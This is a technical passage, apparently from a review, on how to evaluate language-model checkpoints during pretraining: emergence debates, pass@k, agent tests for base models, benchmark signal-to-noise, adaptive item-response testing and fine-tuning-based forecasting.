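Luan and colleagues measured the benefit with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every later checkpoint beats every earlier one and about 0 if scores are unrelated to training time. Across nine benchmarks, the average rose from 0.42 to 0.55 for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 0.57 to 0.65 for one with 2 billion. For MMLU on the smaller model, it rose from 0.64 to 0.85. On Minerva Math, a set of hard mathematics problems, it fell from 0.26 to 0.09, perhaps because they were too hard for models of that size.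 A better prompt can help a model that struggles with the format, but it can't produce a trend if the model solves almost nothing.

A model can also do poorly on long solutions because it has had little practice writing them. The Ling 2.0 developers compared versions of their smallest model with and without chain-of-thought data in mid-training. Adding the data raised its score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 2% to 44%, while its MMLU score stayed at 74%. The data probably taught the model some mathematics too, but the version without them already had a lot of knowledge that its AIME score didn't reflect.

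### Why long answers seem to improve suddenly

If all $n$ tokens of an answer must be right, and each is right with probability $p$ independently of the others, the answer is right with probability $p^n$. A small increase in $p$ can therefore raise the score a lot.

| Accuracy per token | 20-token answer | 200-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 98% | 67% | 2% |
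| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 37% |

A model whose per-token accuracy improves steadily from 90% to 98% would go from failing most 20-token answers to getting two thirds of them right. Its score on 200-token answers would hardly move, reaching only 2%, but would then rise to 37% as per-token accuracy increased to 99.5%.

In practice, the football problem has many correct solutions with different wording, and a model sometimes corrects its own mistakes. Errors also cluster, because a model that sets up the wrong equation will usually get everything after it wrong. The table shows how steady progress can produce a jump, but it isn't a reliable way to calculate a real model's accuracy per token from its test score.

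### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models seem to lack it and larger ones suddenly have it. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many such jumps result from the choice of metric. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit only if the right option ranked first. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many tokens of each answer would have to change to make it correct, the sudden jumps became smooth curves. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

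Jason Wei, whose work had popularized the term, replied that in arithmetic people want the exact answer. Someone who needs to know that a team won 15 games gets little from a model that writes 16, however close the tokens are. On this view, the jump in exact answers is a real change in the model's usefulness, even if some underlying quantity changes smoothly.

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, who did the 2024 research on loss thresholds, raised a different objection. On some tasks, the threshold remained when they rescored the answers with continuous metrics, so an all-or-nothing metric couldn't have caused it. Schaeffer and other researchers later looked at why multiple-choice accuracy remains so hard to forecast. Accuracy depends on the probability the model gives to the particular wrong options as well as to the right one, so a smooth rise in the probability of 15 isn't enough to predict when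 15 will overtake 14.

The comparisons by Qian and colleagues support the argument about metrics for small, early models, where accuracy was by far the least informative score. The Ling 2.0 result is evidence against it, because different training data raised the model's competition score from 2% to 44% on the same metric. Compounding over long solutions may have magnified the effect, but the model had clearly changed. During a training run, the choice of metric matters most while the score is close to zero, because a flat line there can hide steady progress.

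### Many samples per question

One way to look below a score of zero is to let the model try more often. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A success rate of 1% gives about 63% at $k = 100$. In practice $p$ is unknown, so the tester draws $n$ samples, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counts the correct ones, $c$. The usual estimator, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2021 for testing code, is

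$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain no correct one. Suppose 2 of 200 solutions to the football problem are correct. For $k = 100$, the estimator gives 75%, while the simpler formula gives 63% with a rate of 1%. The two differ because 200 samples at a true rate of 1% may well include no correct solution, or one, or four. Averaged over many sets of 200, the estimator gives the true 63%, but the simpler formula comes out too low.

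If a model averages 1% on a benchmark with one sample per question, its pass@100 is about 63% when every question has a 1% chance of being solved on each independent try, but only 1% when the model always solves 1% of the questions and never solves the rest. The gain from repeated sampling therefore shows how widely occasional success is spread over the questions.

In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) applied pass@k to checkpoints. They trained 12 small models in different ways, gave them all the same fine-tuning and compared their rankings before and after. When they scored each base model on a single answer, generated by always taking the most probable token, half of the 66 pairs of models changed order after fine-tuning, so the base scores predicted the order no better than chance. When they used pass@16, 15 pairs changed order. The compute required rises almost in proportion to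 the number of samples.

They attribute the improvement to lower noise, but that can't be the whole explanation. With exactly 16 samples, pass@16 is 1 if any of them is right and 0 otherwise. Compared with a single attempt, its variance is much lower for a question with a 30% success rate but more than ten times as high for one with a 1% success rate. In another experiment, they scored the same 16 samples per problem as pass@1 and as pass@16. On GSM8K, Kendall's tau was 0.50 for pass@1 and 0.72 for pass@16. Since the samples were identical, the gain must have come from giving more weight to problems that the model solves occasionally.

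Lucky guesses become a bigger problem as a tester draws more samples. A model picking at random among four letters would have a 68% chance of choosing the right one at least once in four tries. Wang and colleagues found that pass@4 made scores on CMMLU, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, follow training far less closely, with tau falling from 0.91 to 0.30. They recommend pass@k only for tasks where the model writes its answer. Even among those tasks, the football problem would be a poor choice if the tester checked only the final number. A model guessing any whole number from 0 to 22 would have a 99% chance of writing 15 at least once in 100 tries. Code is safer, because a random program almost never passes a good set of tests.

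### Detecting abilities before scores move

The programming test HumanEval has 164 problems, so with one attempt at each, the lowest score above zero is 0.6%. A checkpoint with a 0.1% success rate on every problem would score zero about 85% of the time. With 100 attempts at each problem, the same checkpoint would produce about 16 correct programs, enough to show that the ability exists and to compare this checkpoint with the next.

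In 2023, Shengding Hu and colleagues built a method called PassUntil on this idea. It keeps sampling until a fixed number of answers, $r$, have passed. If that takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. The method can measure arbitrarily low rates, but lower rates take more attempts. Under the simple model above, raising accuracy per token from 95% to 98% would raise the success rate on a 200-token solution about 500-fold, from one in 28,500 tries to one in 57, yet an ordinary score would barely change.

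The researchers found steady progress in small models that ordinary tests had scored near zero. They used these measurements to predict how well a model with 2.4 billion parameters would write code before they trained it, and the prediction was off by only 0.05%. On some tasks, though, performance rose faster than their standard scaling formula predicted. They concluded that emergence is real in the sense that improvement accelerates, although abilities don't appear suddenly. If so, developers can predict some abilities in advance.

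Pass@k on checkpoints is a successor to PassUntil that uses less compute. It fixes the number of attempts in advance, so the tester knows how much compute the test will need, but it can still miss very rare successes. Both methods require a program that can check the answers automatically, and more attempts won't help if the model misunderstands the prompt.

### Agent tasks

An agent repeatedly issues a command, receives the result and decides what to do next. In the agent version of the football problem, the model would have to list the files, open the right one, count the wins, save the answer and declare the task finished. A model that can count wins could still fail at any of the other steps.

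Until recently, developers usually fine-tuned a checkpoint before trying it on such tasks, or waited for the finished model. Ciarfaglia and colleagues, for example, tested tool use in EngGPT2 only after post-training. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) considered it infeasible to run base models on agent tasks from start to finish, so for *APTBench* they turned records of successful attempts into almost 6,000 questions. A typical question gives the first steps of an attempt, and the model must either choose the best next plan from several options or give the exact next command.

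Six of the models studied had nearly the same MMLU scores, between 86 and 88, but their finished versions differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Scores on the new questions followed the finished models' results much more closely than MMLU scores did.

The questions also produced a false alarm when GLM-4.5, a base model with 355 billion parameters, scored exactly zero at writing the next command in a bug fix. A smaller model from the same family scored 27%. A year later, most of the same researchers ran GLM-4.5 on SWE-bench Verified itself, still without fine-tuning, and it solved 16% to 20% of the problems. Solving those problems requires writing commands, so the zero almost certainly came from the format or the very long prompts.

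*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the later method, ASAP, which presents the task as an unfinished log for the base model to continue. The first three steps come from a finished model's attempt at the same problem. The base model then writes its next thought and command, a program runs the command and adds the output to the log, and this repeats for up to 30 steps. If the model repeats itself or submits its work without editing anything, it gets one hint.

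The layout of the log greatly affected the results. On a sample of 100 problems, one version of Qwen3.5 solved 4% when the log was in JSON, a strict data format, and 33% when it combined headings and plain text with simple tags around the commands. A developer who tried only JSON might have concluded that the model could barely work as an agent. The borrowed opening steps also help, possibly by showing the model which files matter. The researchers checked that these steps didn't give away the solution. Every model got the same steps, so comparisons between checkpoints are more reliable than the absolute scores.

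They then followed an internal model with 30 billion parameters through five stages of training. In the second stage, which added question-answering data and learning-rate decay, the share of valid commands rose from 80% to 97%. But only 36% of attempts produced a usable change to the code and 10% solved the problem, so most failures came from the coding work rather than the command format. Those figures rose to 64% and 27% in the third stage. That stage both introduced records of agents at work and quadrupled the length of text in training, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

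Conventional benchmarks did not capture part of this progress. Over the last third of the third stage, their average rose by 0.09 points, while the agent score rose by 4.35. In the second stage, the conventional average had risen more.

Repeated attempts also distinguished occasional from reliable success. Qwen3-30B solved 7% of the SWE-bench problems on an average attempt and 24% at least once in eight attempts. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 46% at least once, so its successes were concentrated on a minority of them. It failed every problem at least once. MiMo-V2.5, the strongest of the six base models in that setup, solved 82 of the 500 problems on all eight attempts.

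MiMo's finished version solved 74% of the problems on an average attempt, compared with 38% for the base model. The two ran under different setups, so post-training may not account for the whole gap. Much of the gap seems to arise because the base model often didn't complete the task. It formally submitted its work in 27% of attempts and left the code unchanged in 35%, while the finished model submitted in 89% and left the code unchanged in 2%.

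## What repeated benchmark scores show in open training runs

When developers publish many checkpoints from a training run, outsiders can give each one the same test and plot the scores. The scores usually rise over the run, but they fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model had scores spanning 1.7 percentage points on ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. A developer comparing two training datasets may be looking for a difference no bigger than that.

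### Two kinds of error

A score is uncertain partly because a test has a limited number of questions. If a model can answer half of all possible questions of some kind, its score on a random 1,000 of them has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

or about 1.6 points. Four times as many questions would halve this question-sampling error. It also matters less within a single run, because every checkpoint gets the same questions. An unusually easy set raises all the scores together and hardly changes the shape of the curve.

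The other kind of error comes from the model. Each training step changes the weights slightly, which can flip the result when two answers are nearly tied. Extra questions average out these flips only if they are independent, and they may not be. If a few steps make a model slightly more inclined to answer "yes", hundreds of answers to yes/no questions can change at once. Something like this may happen on BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about short passages. Heineman and colleagues found that its scores had little question-sampling error but a lot of noise between checkpoints. They also generated a multiple-choice test of about 30,000 questions from Wikipedia articles, and its scores were noisier between checkpoints than scores on 300 questions from ARC Easy, the easier companion to ARC Challenge.

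### An effect that depends on the checkpoint

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, which studies a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before ordinary pretraining. Earlier researchers had found that such a warm-up helps and suggested that it teaches the model something about grammar. The new experiments compared models that differed only in whether they had the warm-up.

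One of the tests was BLiMP, which contains 67,000 pairs of sentences. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The table shows how many points the warm-up added to the BLiMP scores of models with 3 billion parameters, trained on two bodies of text. For comparison, it includes the average of ten other tests, which cover reading, science, common sense and word prediction.

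| Pretraining tokens | BLiMP, web text | BLiMP, mixed text | Ten tests, web text | Ten tests, mixed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 billion | +3.0 | −3.1 | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| 42 billion | +3.1 | −10.3 | +0.7 | +1.6 |
| 63 billion | −2.2 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| 84 billion | −0.7 | +1.3 | +0.8 | +1.3 |
| 100 billion | −15.5 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +1.2 |

A researcher who tested the web-text models only at 42 billion tokens would report that the warm-up improved grammar by 3.1 points. The average over all five checkpoints is a loss of 2.5 points, but without the last checkpoint it would be a gain of 0.8. Question-sampling error can't explain these swings, since it is only about 0.15 points with 67,000 pairs and a score near 80%. The final difference of −15.5 points is also odd because it comes after learning-rate decay, when scores normally settle. It could reflect a real weakness in one of the models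 or a fault in the evaluation. The warm-up's effect on the ten-test average, measured on the same checkpoints, was positive every time and never moved by more than a point.

For their main experiments, Yamaguchi and colleagues tested each model every 1,000 steps and averaged the six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000. They called a gain stable only if it was larger than its standard deviation across those checkpoints. The warm-up produced a stable gain on the ten-test average in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and training text. It raised the average BLiMP score in 9 of the 12, but that gain was stable in only one. They concluded that the warm-up mostly helps models retrieve earlier parts of a text, and that grammar doesn't explain the benefit. Most of BLiMP's instability came from its items on meaning, such as the correct use of quantifiers. On these items, the warm-up's effect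 had a standard deviation of 5.7 points across checkpoints, compared with 0.9 for syntax.

Averaging scores across a run's checkpoints smooths out the jitter within that run, but it doesn't remove the chance effects of its starting weights or data order. The researchers repeated only one setting with different random seeds and ran every other configuration once.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

Noise matters only in relation to the differences a test is supposed to detect. Heineman and colleagues therefore compare two quantities. For the scores $m_1, \dots, m_n$ of the last $n$ checkpoints of one run, with mean $\bar m$, and the final scores $M_j$ of different models trained with similar amounts of computing power, with mean $\bar M$,

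$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{\bar m}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-\bar m)^2}, \qquad \text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|M_j-M_k|}{\bar M}$$

The signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and the noise is the standard deviation of scores across checkpoints, both divided by the average score. Among one group of small models, for example, CommonsenseQA and MMLU had almost the same signal, 0.056 and 0.054, but the noise was 0.010 for CommonsenseQA and 0.004 for MMLU. Their signal-to-noise ratios were therefore about 6 and 14.

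To see whether the ratio is useful, the researchers evaluated 375 models with between 60 million and 32 billion parameters on 30 benchmarks. One set included models of several sizes trained on each of 25 bodies of text. For every pair of texts, the researchers checked whether the small models' scores put the two in the same order as the scores of models with about 1 billion parameters. They call the share of pairs in the same order "decision accuracy", which would be 50% by chance. The ratio of signal to noise accounted for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while signal or noise alone had little relation to it. When the researchers used small models to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model, their errors were larger on noisier benchmarks.

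The researchers considered more than 20 measures of how spread out different models' scores are, and kept the one that best predicted decision accuracy. The ordinary standard deviation did almost as well, so this selection gives little reason for suspicion. They also trained 20 extra models to check their measure of noise, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Tests whose scores fluctuated from checkpoint to checkpoint also tended to vary between these runs, so a developer can identify noisy tests without repeating the training.

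The ratio changes with the size of the model, as it does here for the final checkpoints of OLMo 2:

| Test | What it asks for | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Likeliest ending to a passage | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| TriviaQA | Short factual answers | 28.2 | 47.0 | 60.4 | 27.2 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 14.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
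| SocialIQA | Sense of everyday social situations | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 3.8 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Minerva MATH | Hard mathematics problems | 2.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 3.6 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| MBPP | Short programs | 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

HellaSwag separates small models very well, but it separates larger models less well because their scores all approach the maximum. Mathematics and code benchmarks are almost useless for separating small models. For the smallest model, the standard deviation of the MBPP score between checkpoints was larger than the gap between the best and worst models. TriviaQA separated models well at every size. These results depend on the comparison group, which here consists of at least eight models from various developers at each size.

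Noise in the middle of a run may also be higher than these figures, which all come from the end of training, when the learning rate has fallen or is falling. Scores vary more while the learning rate is high.

When an average over many tests has a low ratio, Heineman and colleagues recommend comparing models on single tests with a high one. Part of their evidence looks faulty. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average of the knowledge tests has 4.9% noise, although none of the 18 knowledge tests listed separately exceeds 2.5%. By this measure, an average can't be noisier than the noisiest score in it. Some checkpoints probably lacked results for some tests, which would make the average jump regardless of the model's performance. But the advice doesn't depend entirely on these cases, because HellaSwag alone had a higher ratio than the average of a standard set of nine tests at every model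 size.

### Three ways to get more out of a test

The first intervention in *Signal and Noise* was to drop the noisiest parts of a test. A set of 16 MMLU subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than all 57, and using it raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Using only six topics from the generated Wikipedia test raised decision accuracy by 5 points. Heineman and colleagues suspected that noisy subjects contain more mistakes in the answer key. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions have errors, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About 7 would be expected by chance, so the connection is weak. Dropping parts of a test also changes what its score means. BLiMP scores would be much steadier without the items on meaning, but the benchmark would then mainly test word forms and syntax.

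Another option is to average the scores of neighboring checkpoints. If their errors were independent, averaging five would reduce the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2. But neighboring checkpoints share some of their errors, and while a score is rising, the average lags behind the current score. When the researchers averaged the scores of both the small and the large models, decision accuracy on the 30-test average rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. Gains on single tests were mostly below one point, and accuracy fell slightly on a few. Partway through a run, a moving average of the scores predicted the final order of the 1-billion-parameter models better than the latest score did at almost every step.

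In October 2025, Yuto Nishida, Masaru Isonuma and Yusuke Oda found the same instability in both overall scores and answers to individual questions. They steadied the results by averaging the weights of neighboring checkpoints or by combining their outputs. Averaging weights needs only one evaluation, but it creates a new model that is often better than any of the original checkpoints. *Every Activation Boosted* reports that the developers of Ling 2.0 merged checkpoints instead of lowering the learning rate, and that this improved benchmark results by 1% to 2% on average, an advantage that lasted through post-training. Averaging scores leaves the checkpoints unchanged, so it is better for tracking a particular run, but it requires testing each checkpoint.

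The biggest improvement came from scoring models by the bits per byte they need to encode the correct answer, instead of by how many answers they get right. At about 1 billion parameters, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP and from 1.9 to 88.6 on Minerva MATH. With ordinary scores on Minerva MATH, models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two larger models would do better only 51% of the time, about the same as chance. With bits per byte, they were right 90% of the time. Across all the benchmarks, decision accuracy improved on 90%, and forecasts for the 13-billion-parameter model improved on 73%. One exception was SQuAD, a reading test, where the forecast error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

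Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy using the same score to rank both the small and the large models. The 90% therefore means that bits per byte in small models predict bits per byte in larger ones. It doesn't show that they predict which of the larger models will solve more problems, which is usually what a developer wants to know.

### Adaptive testing

Many questions on a fixed test provide little information about a model in training, because most are too hard for it early on and many are too easy later. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method from computerized exams for people, which choose each question based on the answers so far.

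The method relies on item response theory, a statistical model of test-taking. It assumes that a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $b$ is the difficulty of the question and $a$ is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. With $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, a model of ability 0 has a 50% chance of success, a model of ability 1 has 88% and a model of ability 3 has 99.8%.

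The information that an answer provides about ability is $a^2P(1-P)$, which is largest when the chance of success is 50%. In the example, it is 1.0 for the model of ability 0 and about 0.01 for the model of ability 3, so it would take roughly 100 such easy questions to learn as much as from one well-matched question. The standard error of the estimated ability is about one divided by the square root of the total information, so 25 questions with an information of 1.0 each would reduce it to about 0.2.

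Hofmann and colleagues estimated $a$ and $b$ for every question from the published results of 102 base models, excluding the models they planned to test and closely related ones. In the test, every checkpoint starts with the same question. After each answer, a program updates the estimate of $\theta$ and picks the unused question with the most information at that level.

They tried this on six training runs: Amber, K2, two sizes of Pythia and two generations of OLMo. They tested 61 to 94 checkpoints from each run on six benchmarks. The results below are averages, and lower numbers are better.

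| Method | Rank distance, 10 questions | Rank distance, 100 questions | Variation, 10 questions | Variation, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 19.8 |
| Random questions, estimated ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 18.2 | 17.8 |
| Adaptive questions, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

Rank distance measures validity by how far a model's rank on one test is from its rank on another test of the same ability, such as ARC Challenge and MMLU. Variation is the total size of the rises and falls between checkpoints divided by the net change over the run, so a perfectly steady rise scores about 1. With 100 questions, most of the gain in validity comes from estimating ability, and most of the gain in steadiness comes from choosing questions adaptively. Earlier methods based on item response theory used a fixed set of questions, and some of them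 made the curves less steady than plain accuracy did.

The exact size of the improvement in variation may be unreliable, because dividing by the net change produces enormous values when a score ends up close to where it started. Accuracy on the complete benchmarks had an average variation of 23.8, compared with 10.2 for accuracy on 500 random questions. Using fewer questions shouldn't make a curve steadier, so a few nearly flat curves probably dominate these averages.

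Other results support adaptive testing more directly. During the last 30% of training, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions hardly improved, but its estimated ability kept rising because the adaptive test had switched to harder questions. The method also avoids faulty questions, which are usually bad at separating stronger models from weaker ones. A random sample of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabeled questions on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive sample.

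The method's main requirement is a large set of earlier results. If none of the 102 models solved a question, their results don't show whether it was slightly or far too hard for them, so someone has to update the estimates as models improve. Developers of a new kind of test would first have to run it on many base models to get these results.

### Choosing tests by how their scores behave

The Ling 2.0 developers wanted benchmarks that were stable and whose scores agreed with results after post-training. Agreement is harder to check, but without it, a stable benchmark could be measuring something that doesn't matter by then.

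Qian and colleagues had no post-trained models to compare with and judged test setups only by whether the scores rose during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. They ignored the first half of training when they measured consistency, because the ranking changes so much in that period. A developer who uses scores from that period to choose a dataset may well find that a different one looks better a few checkpoints later.

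The researchers found that using several wordings of each question generally works better than using one. Taking the best result over all the wordings did best in the comparison with chance, but partly because the highest of several varying scores is above their mean. For this reason, the best wording beat the average wording by 3.0 points of accuracy after only 2 billion tokens. Taking the average avoids this bias. The preferred setups also changed with scale. When the researchers scored every setup on small and on larger models, the correlation between the two sets of scores was between 0.30 and 0.66, depending on the language. A test that works well on a small trial model therefore needs to be checked again on the full-sized one.

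Criteria like these suit arithmetic better than behavior, because a model should get better at arithmetic as it trains. If a model became more willing to repeat falsehoods during training, its falling honesty score would be an important result, but it would count against the test under Qian and colleagues' criteria, which favor tests with rising scores. Hofmann and colleagues' measure ignores the direction of the trend, so a steady fall counts as much as a steady rise.

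### What the standard suites cover

The English-language suites in these studies consist almost entirely of capability tests.

| Study | Knowledge and reading | Common sense | Mathematics | Code | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heineman and colleagues | MMLU, ARC, TriviaQA, SQuAD and others | HellaSwag, PIQA, SocialIQA and others | GSM8K, Minerva MATH and variants | HumanEval, MBPP and variants | None |
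| Hofmann and colleagues | MMLU, ARC Challenge | HellaSwag, WinoGrande | GSM8K | None | TruthfulQA |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | RACE, SciQ, ARC Easy and others | HellaSwag, PIQA, COPA, SocialIQA | None | None | Word prediction, grammar, retrieval of earlier text |

Heineman and colleagues chose their 30 benchmarks because they are widely used in pretraining, so the lack of a safety test among them probably reflects common practice. MMLU does include questions on moral scenarios, but a model can correctly identify which actions most people would consider wrong and still behave badly.

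TruthfulQA comes closest to a safety test. Its 817 questions invite common misconceptions, such as those about the effects of frequent knuckle cracking. In the multiple-choice version, a model does well if it assigns higher probability to the true answers than to the popular false ones. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, who created the test, found that larger models were often less truthful. A plausible reason is that as models get better at predicting human writing, they also get better at predicting human mistakes.

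Amber's score on TruthfulQA fell during pretraining. But when Hofmann and colleagues fitted a single ability to all six benchmarks at once, Amber's ability on TruthfulQA appeared to rise, because the calculation gave more weight to questions on which success correlates with general ability. They then fitted each benchmark separately, which also gave better results in general. Any index that combines many capability tests with one test of behavior could hide a decline on the behavior test in the same way.

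This makes TruthfulQA more than another knowledge test, but it covers only a small part of safety. It measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions when asked a direct question. It doesn't test whether the model deceives when it has a reason to, or whether it helps with harmful requests. As with any tendency of a base model, the result depends partly on the prompt.

Truthfulness is also hard to measure well. Even with 100 adaptive questions, TruthfulQA had the highest variation of the six benchmarks, at 9.8. Hofmann and colleagues could not calculate its validity because no other test in their set measured the same thing. A developer who saw the score drop by a few points between two checkpoints would need several more checkpoints to tell whether the model had become less truthful.

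## Training further from a checkpoint to see what it can become

Besides testing a checkpoint as it is, a developer can train a copy a little further and test the copy. This can reveal an ability that the original checkpoint's score doesn't show. To compare checkpoints, researchers give each one the same extra training, with the same examples, number of passes and learning rate. If the copy of a later checkpoint then does better, the improvement comes from the pretraining in between or from chance.

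For a checkpoint $M_t$, extra training $F$ and a test score $S$, the gain is

$$G_t = S(F(M_t)) - S(M_t)$$

Suppose a checkpoint solves none of a set of word problems, but solves 30% after fine-tuning on a few thousand similar ones. The fine-tuning may have taught the model arithmetic or brought out arithmetic it had already learned. A much earlier checkpoint can serve as a control. If it reaches 25% after the same fine-tuning, the pretraining between the two checkpoints added only about 5 points.

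The raw checkpoint also needs a good prompt, or part of the gain from further training will come from learning the format. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to successive checkpoints, gives the raw checkpoints eight solved examples and the trained copies none, because the copies learned the format during training.

*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) applied this design to image classifiers before today's language models existed. Later checkpoints were generally better starting points, but the benefit stopped growing by the 10th checkpoint for recognizing quick sketches and at about the 60th for photographs and clip art.

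### Progress that raw scores miss

Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned checkpoints from across the training of OLMo-1B, an early Ai2 model with 1 billion parameters. One of their tests was MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The raw checkpoints' MNLI scores stayed flat throughout pretraining, even with solved examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning on 6,000 MNLI examples, every checkpoint did much better, and later checkpoints did better than earlier ones, so pretraining had been improving something useful for MNLI that the raw scores didn't show.

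HellaSwag showed the opposite pattern. Raw scores rose early and leveled off, and fine-tuning didn't help at any checkpoint, even the early ones with low scores. Sun and Dredze concluded that a model can learn some tasks from pretraining alone, while progress on others appears only after fine-tuning. However, the MNLI copies trained on MNLI itself, while the HellaSwag copies trained on a general set of instructions. This difference can't fully explain the results, because BoolQ behaved like MNLI even though it was tested after the same general training as HellaSwag.

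Further pretraining stopped improving the fine-tuned models at about step 424,000, or roughly 1.8 trillion tokens. Without fine-tuning, the scores that improved at all leveled off earlier, at about step 342,000. Sun and Dredze suggested that developers on a small budget could stop pretraining early and fine-tune instead. But they had only one small model with usable checkpoints, and they did not repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds.

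In their results, fine-tuning on classification tasks also lowered scores by an average of 61% on tasks that require writing. A fine-tuned copy is therefore a fair test only of the ability it was trained for, and a developer who wants to test ten abilities may need ten copies.

Training data can have a similar delayed effect. *Front-Loading Reasoning*, by Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, found that some benefits of high-quality pretraining data appeared only after fine-tuning. A developer who compared two datasets only by scores taken before fine-tuning could reject the better one.

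### Forecasting abilities by fine-tuning

In 2024, Charlie Snell, Eric Wallace, Dan Klein and Sergey Levine used fine-tuning to forecast abilities that current models didn't yet show. They fine-tuned models and checkpoints of different strengths on varying amounts of data for a task. For each amount of data, accuracy stayed near chance in the weaker models and began to rise once the pretraining loss was low enough. With more fine-tuning data, the rise began at weaker models.

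They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to the few examples that fit in a prompt, to estimate the loss at which a model would begin to succeed without fine-tuning. On four standard tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, the method could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability.

The method works only if some fine-tuned models score above chance, because developers can't fit a curve to flat results. It also needs training data for the task. To test for a dangerous ability, developers would have to collect examples of it and train a copy of the model on them.

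*Before They Can Solve* (2026) looks for ways to predict, with less compute, how well a base model will work as a coding agent, and uses fine-tuning to check the predictions. It gives three base models the same fine-tuning on 16.8 billion tokens. The table compares the fine-tuned models' results on SWE-bench Verified with the base models' results on three tests built from records of coding attempts.

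| Base model | Solved after identical fine-tuning | Solved by the developer's finished model | Bits per byte on decisive actions | Correct patch chosen from a list | Pass@32 from a partial attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 28.5% | 38.8% | 0.149 | 33.4% | 13.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 53.1% | 60.5% | 0.100 | 34.4% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 61.2% | 69.2% | 0.092 | 36.2% | 46.9% |

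The developers' own post-training produced scores 7 to 10 points higher than the identical fine-tuning did, but the models' ranking and the gaps between them hardly changed. Most of the difference between the finished models seems to have already existed in their base models.

All three raw tests also put the models in the right order, although a random ordering of three models would be right one time in six. The multiple-choice test separated the two Nemotron models by only one point, while their fine-tuned scores were 25 points apart, so it would be a poor way to compare neighboring checkpoints.

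### Checkpoints of a longer run

Fine-tuning doesn't make up for everything that a partly trained model lacks. Qi and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter models, one on 20 billion tokens and one on 40 billion, each with complete learning-rate decay. They compared these with checkpoints at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. They fine-tuned all four models for one pass over 100,000 examples, then tested them on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

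| Model | Short language tests, before fine-tuning | Level 1, single answer | Level 1, pass@16 | Level 2, single answer | Level 2, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion, complete run | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 | 3.36 | 15.10 |
| 20 billion, checkpoint | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 12.64 |
| 40 billion, complete run | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 | 3.36 | 14.88 |
| 40 billion, checkpoint | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 | 2.68 | 8.72 |

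The checkpoints scored lower in every column. The gap was under half a point on the short language tests but reached 8.6 points on pass@16. The single-answer scores are less informative because they rest on few correct answers. Level 1 has 437 problems, so 2.75% and 2.52% are 12 and 11 correct answers.

Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing end of the training schedule, which includes learning-rate decay and repeated data. Decay is the more likely cause, because their source of web text was far larger than 40 billion tokens, enough for a short run without repetition.

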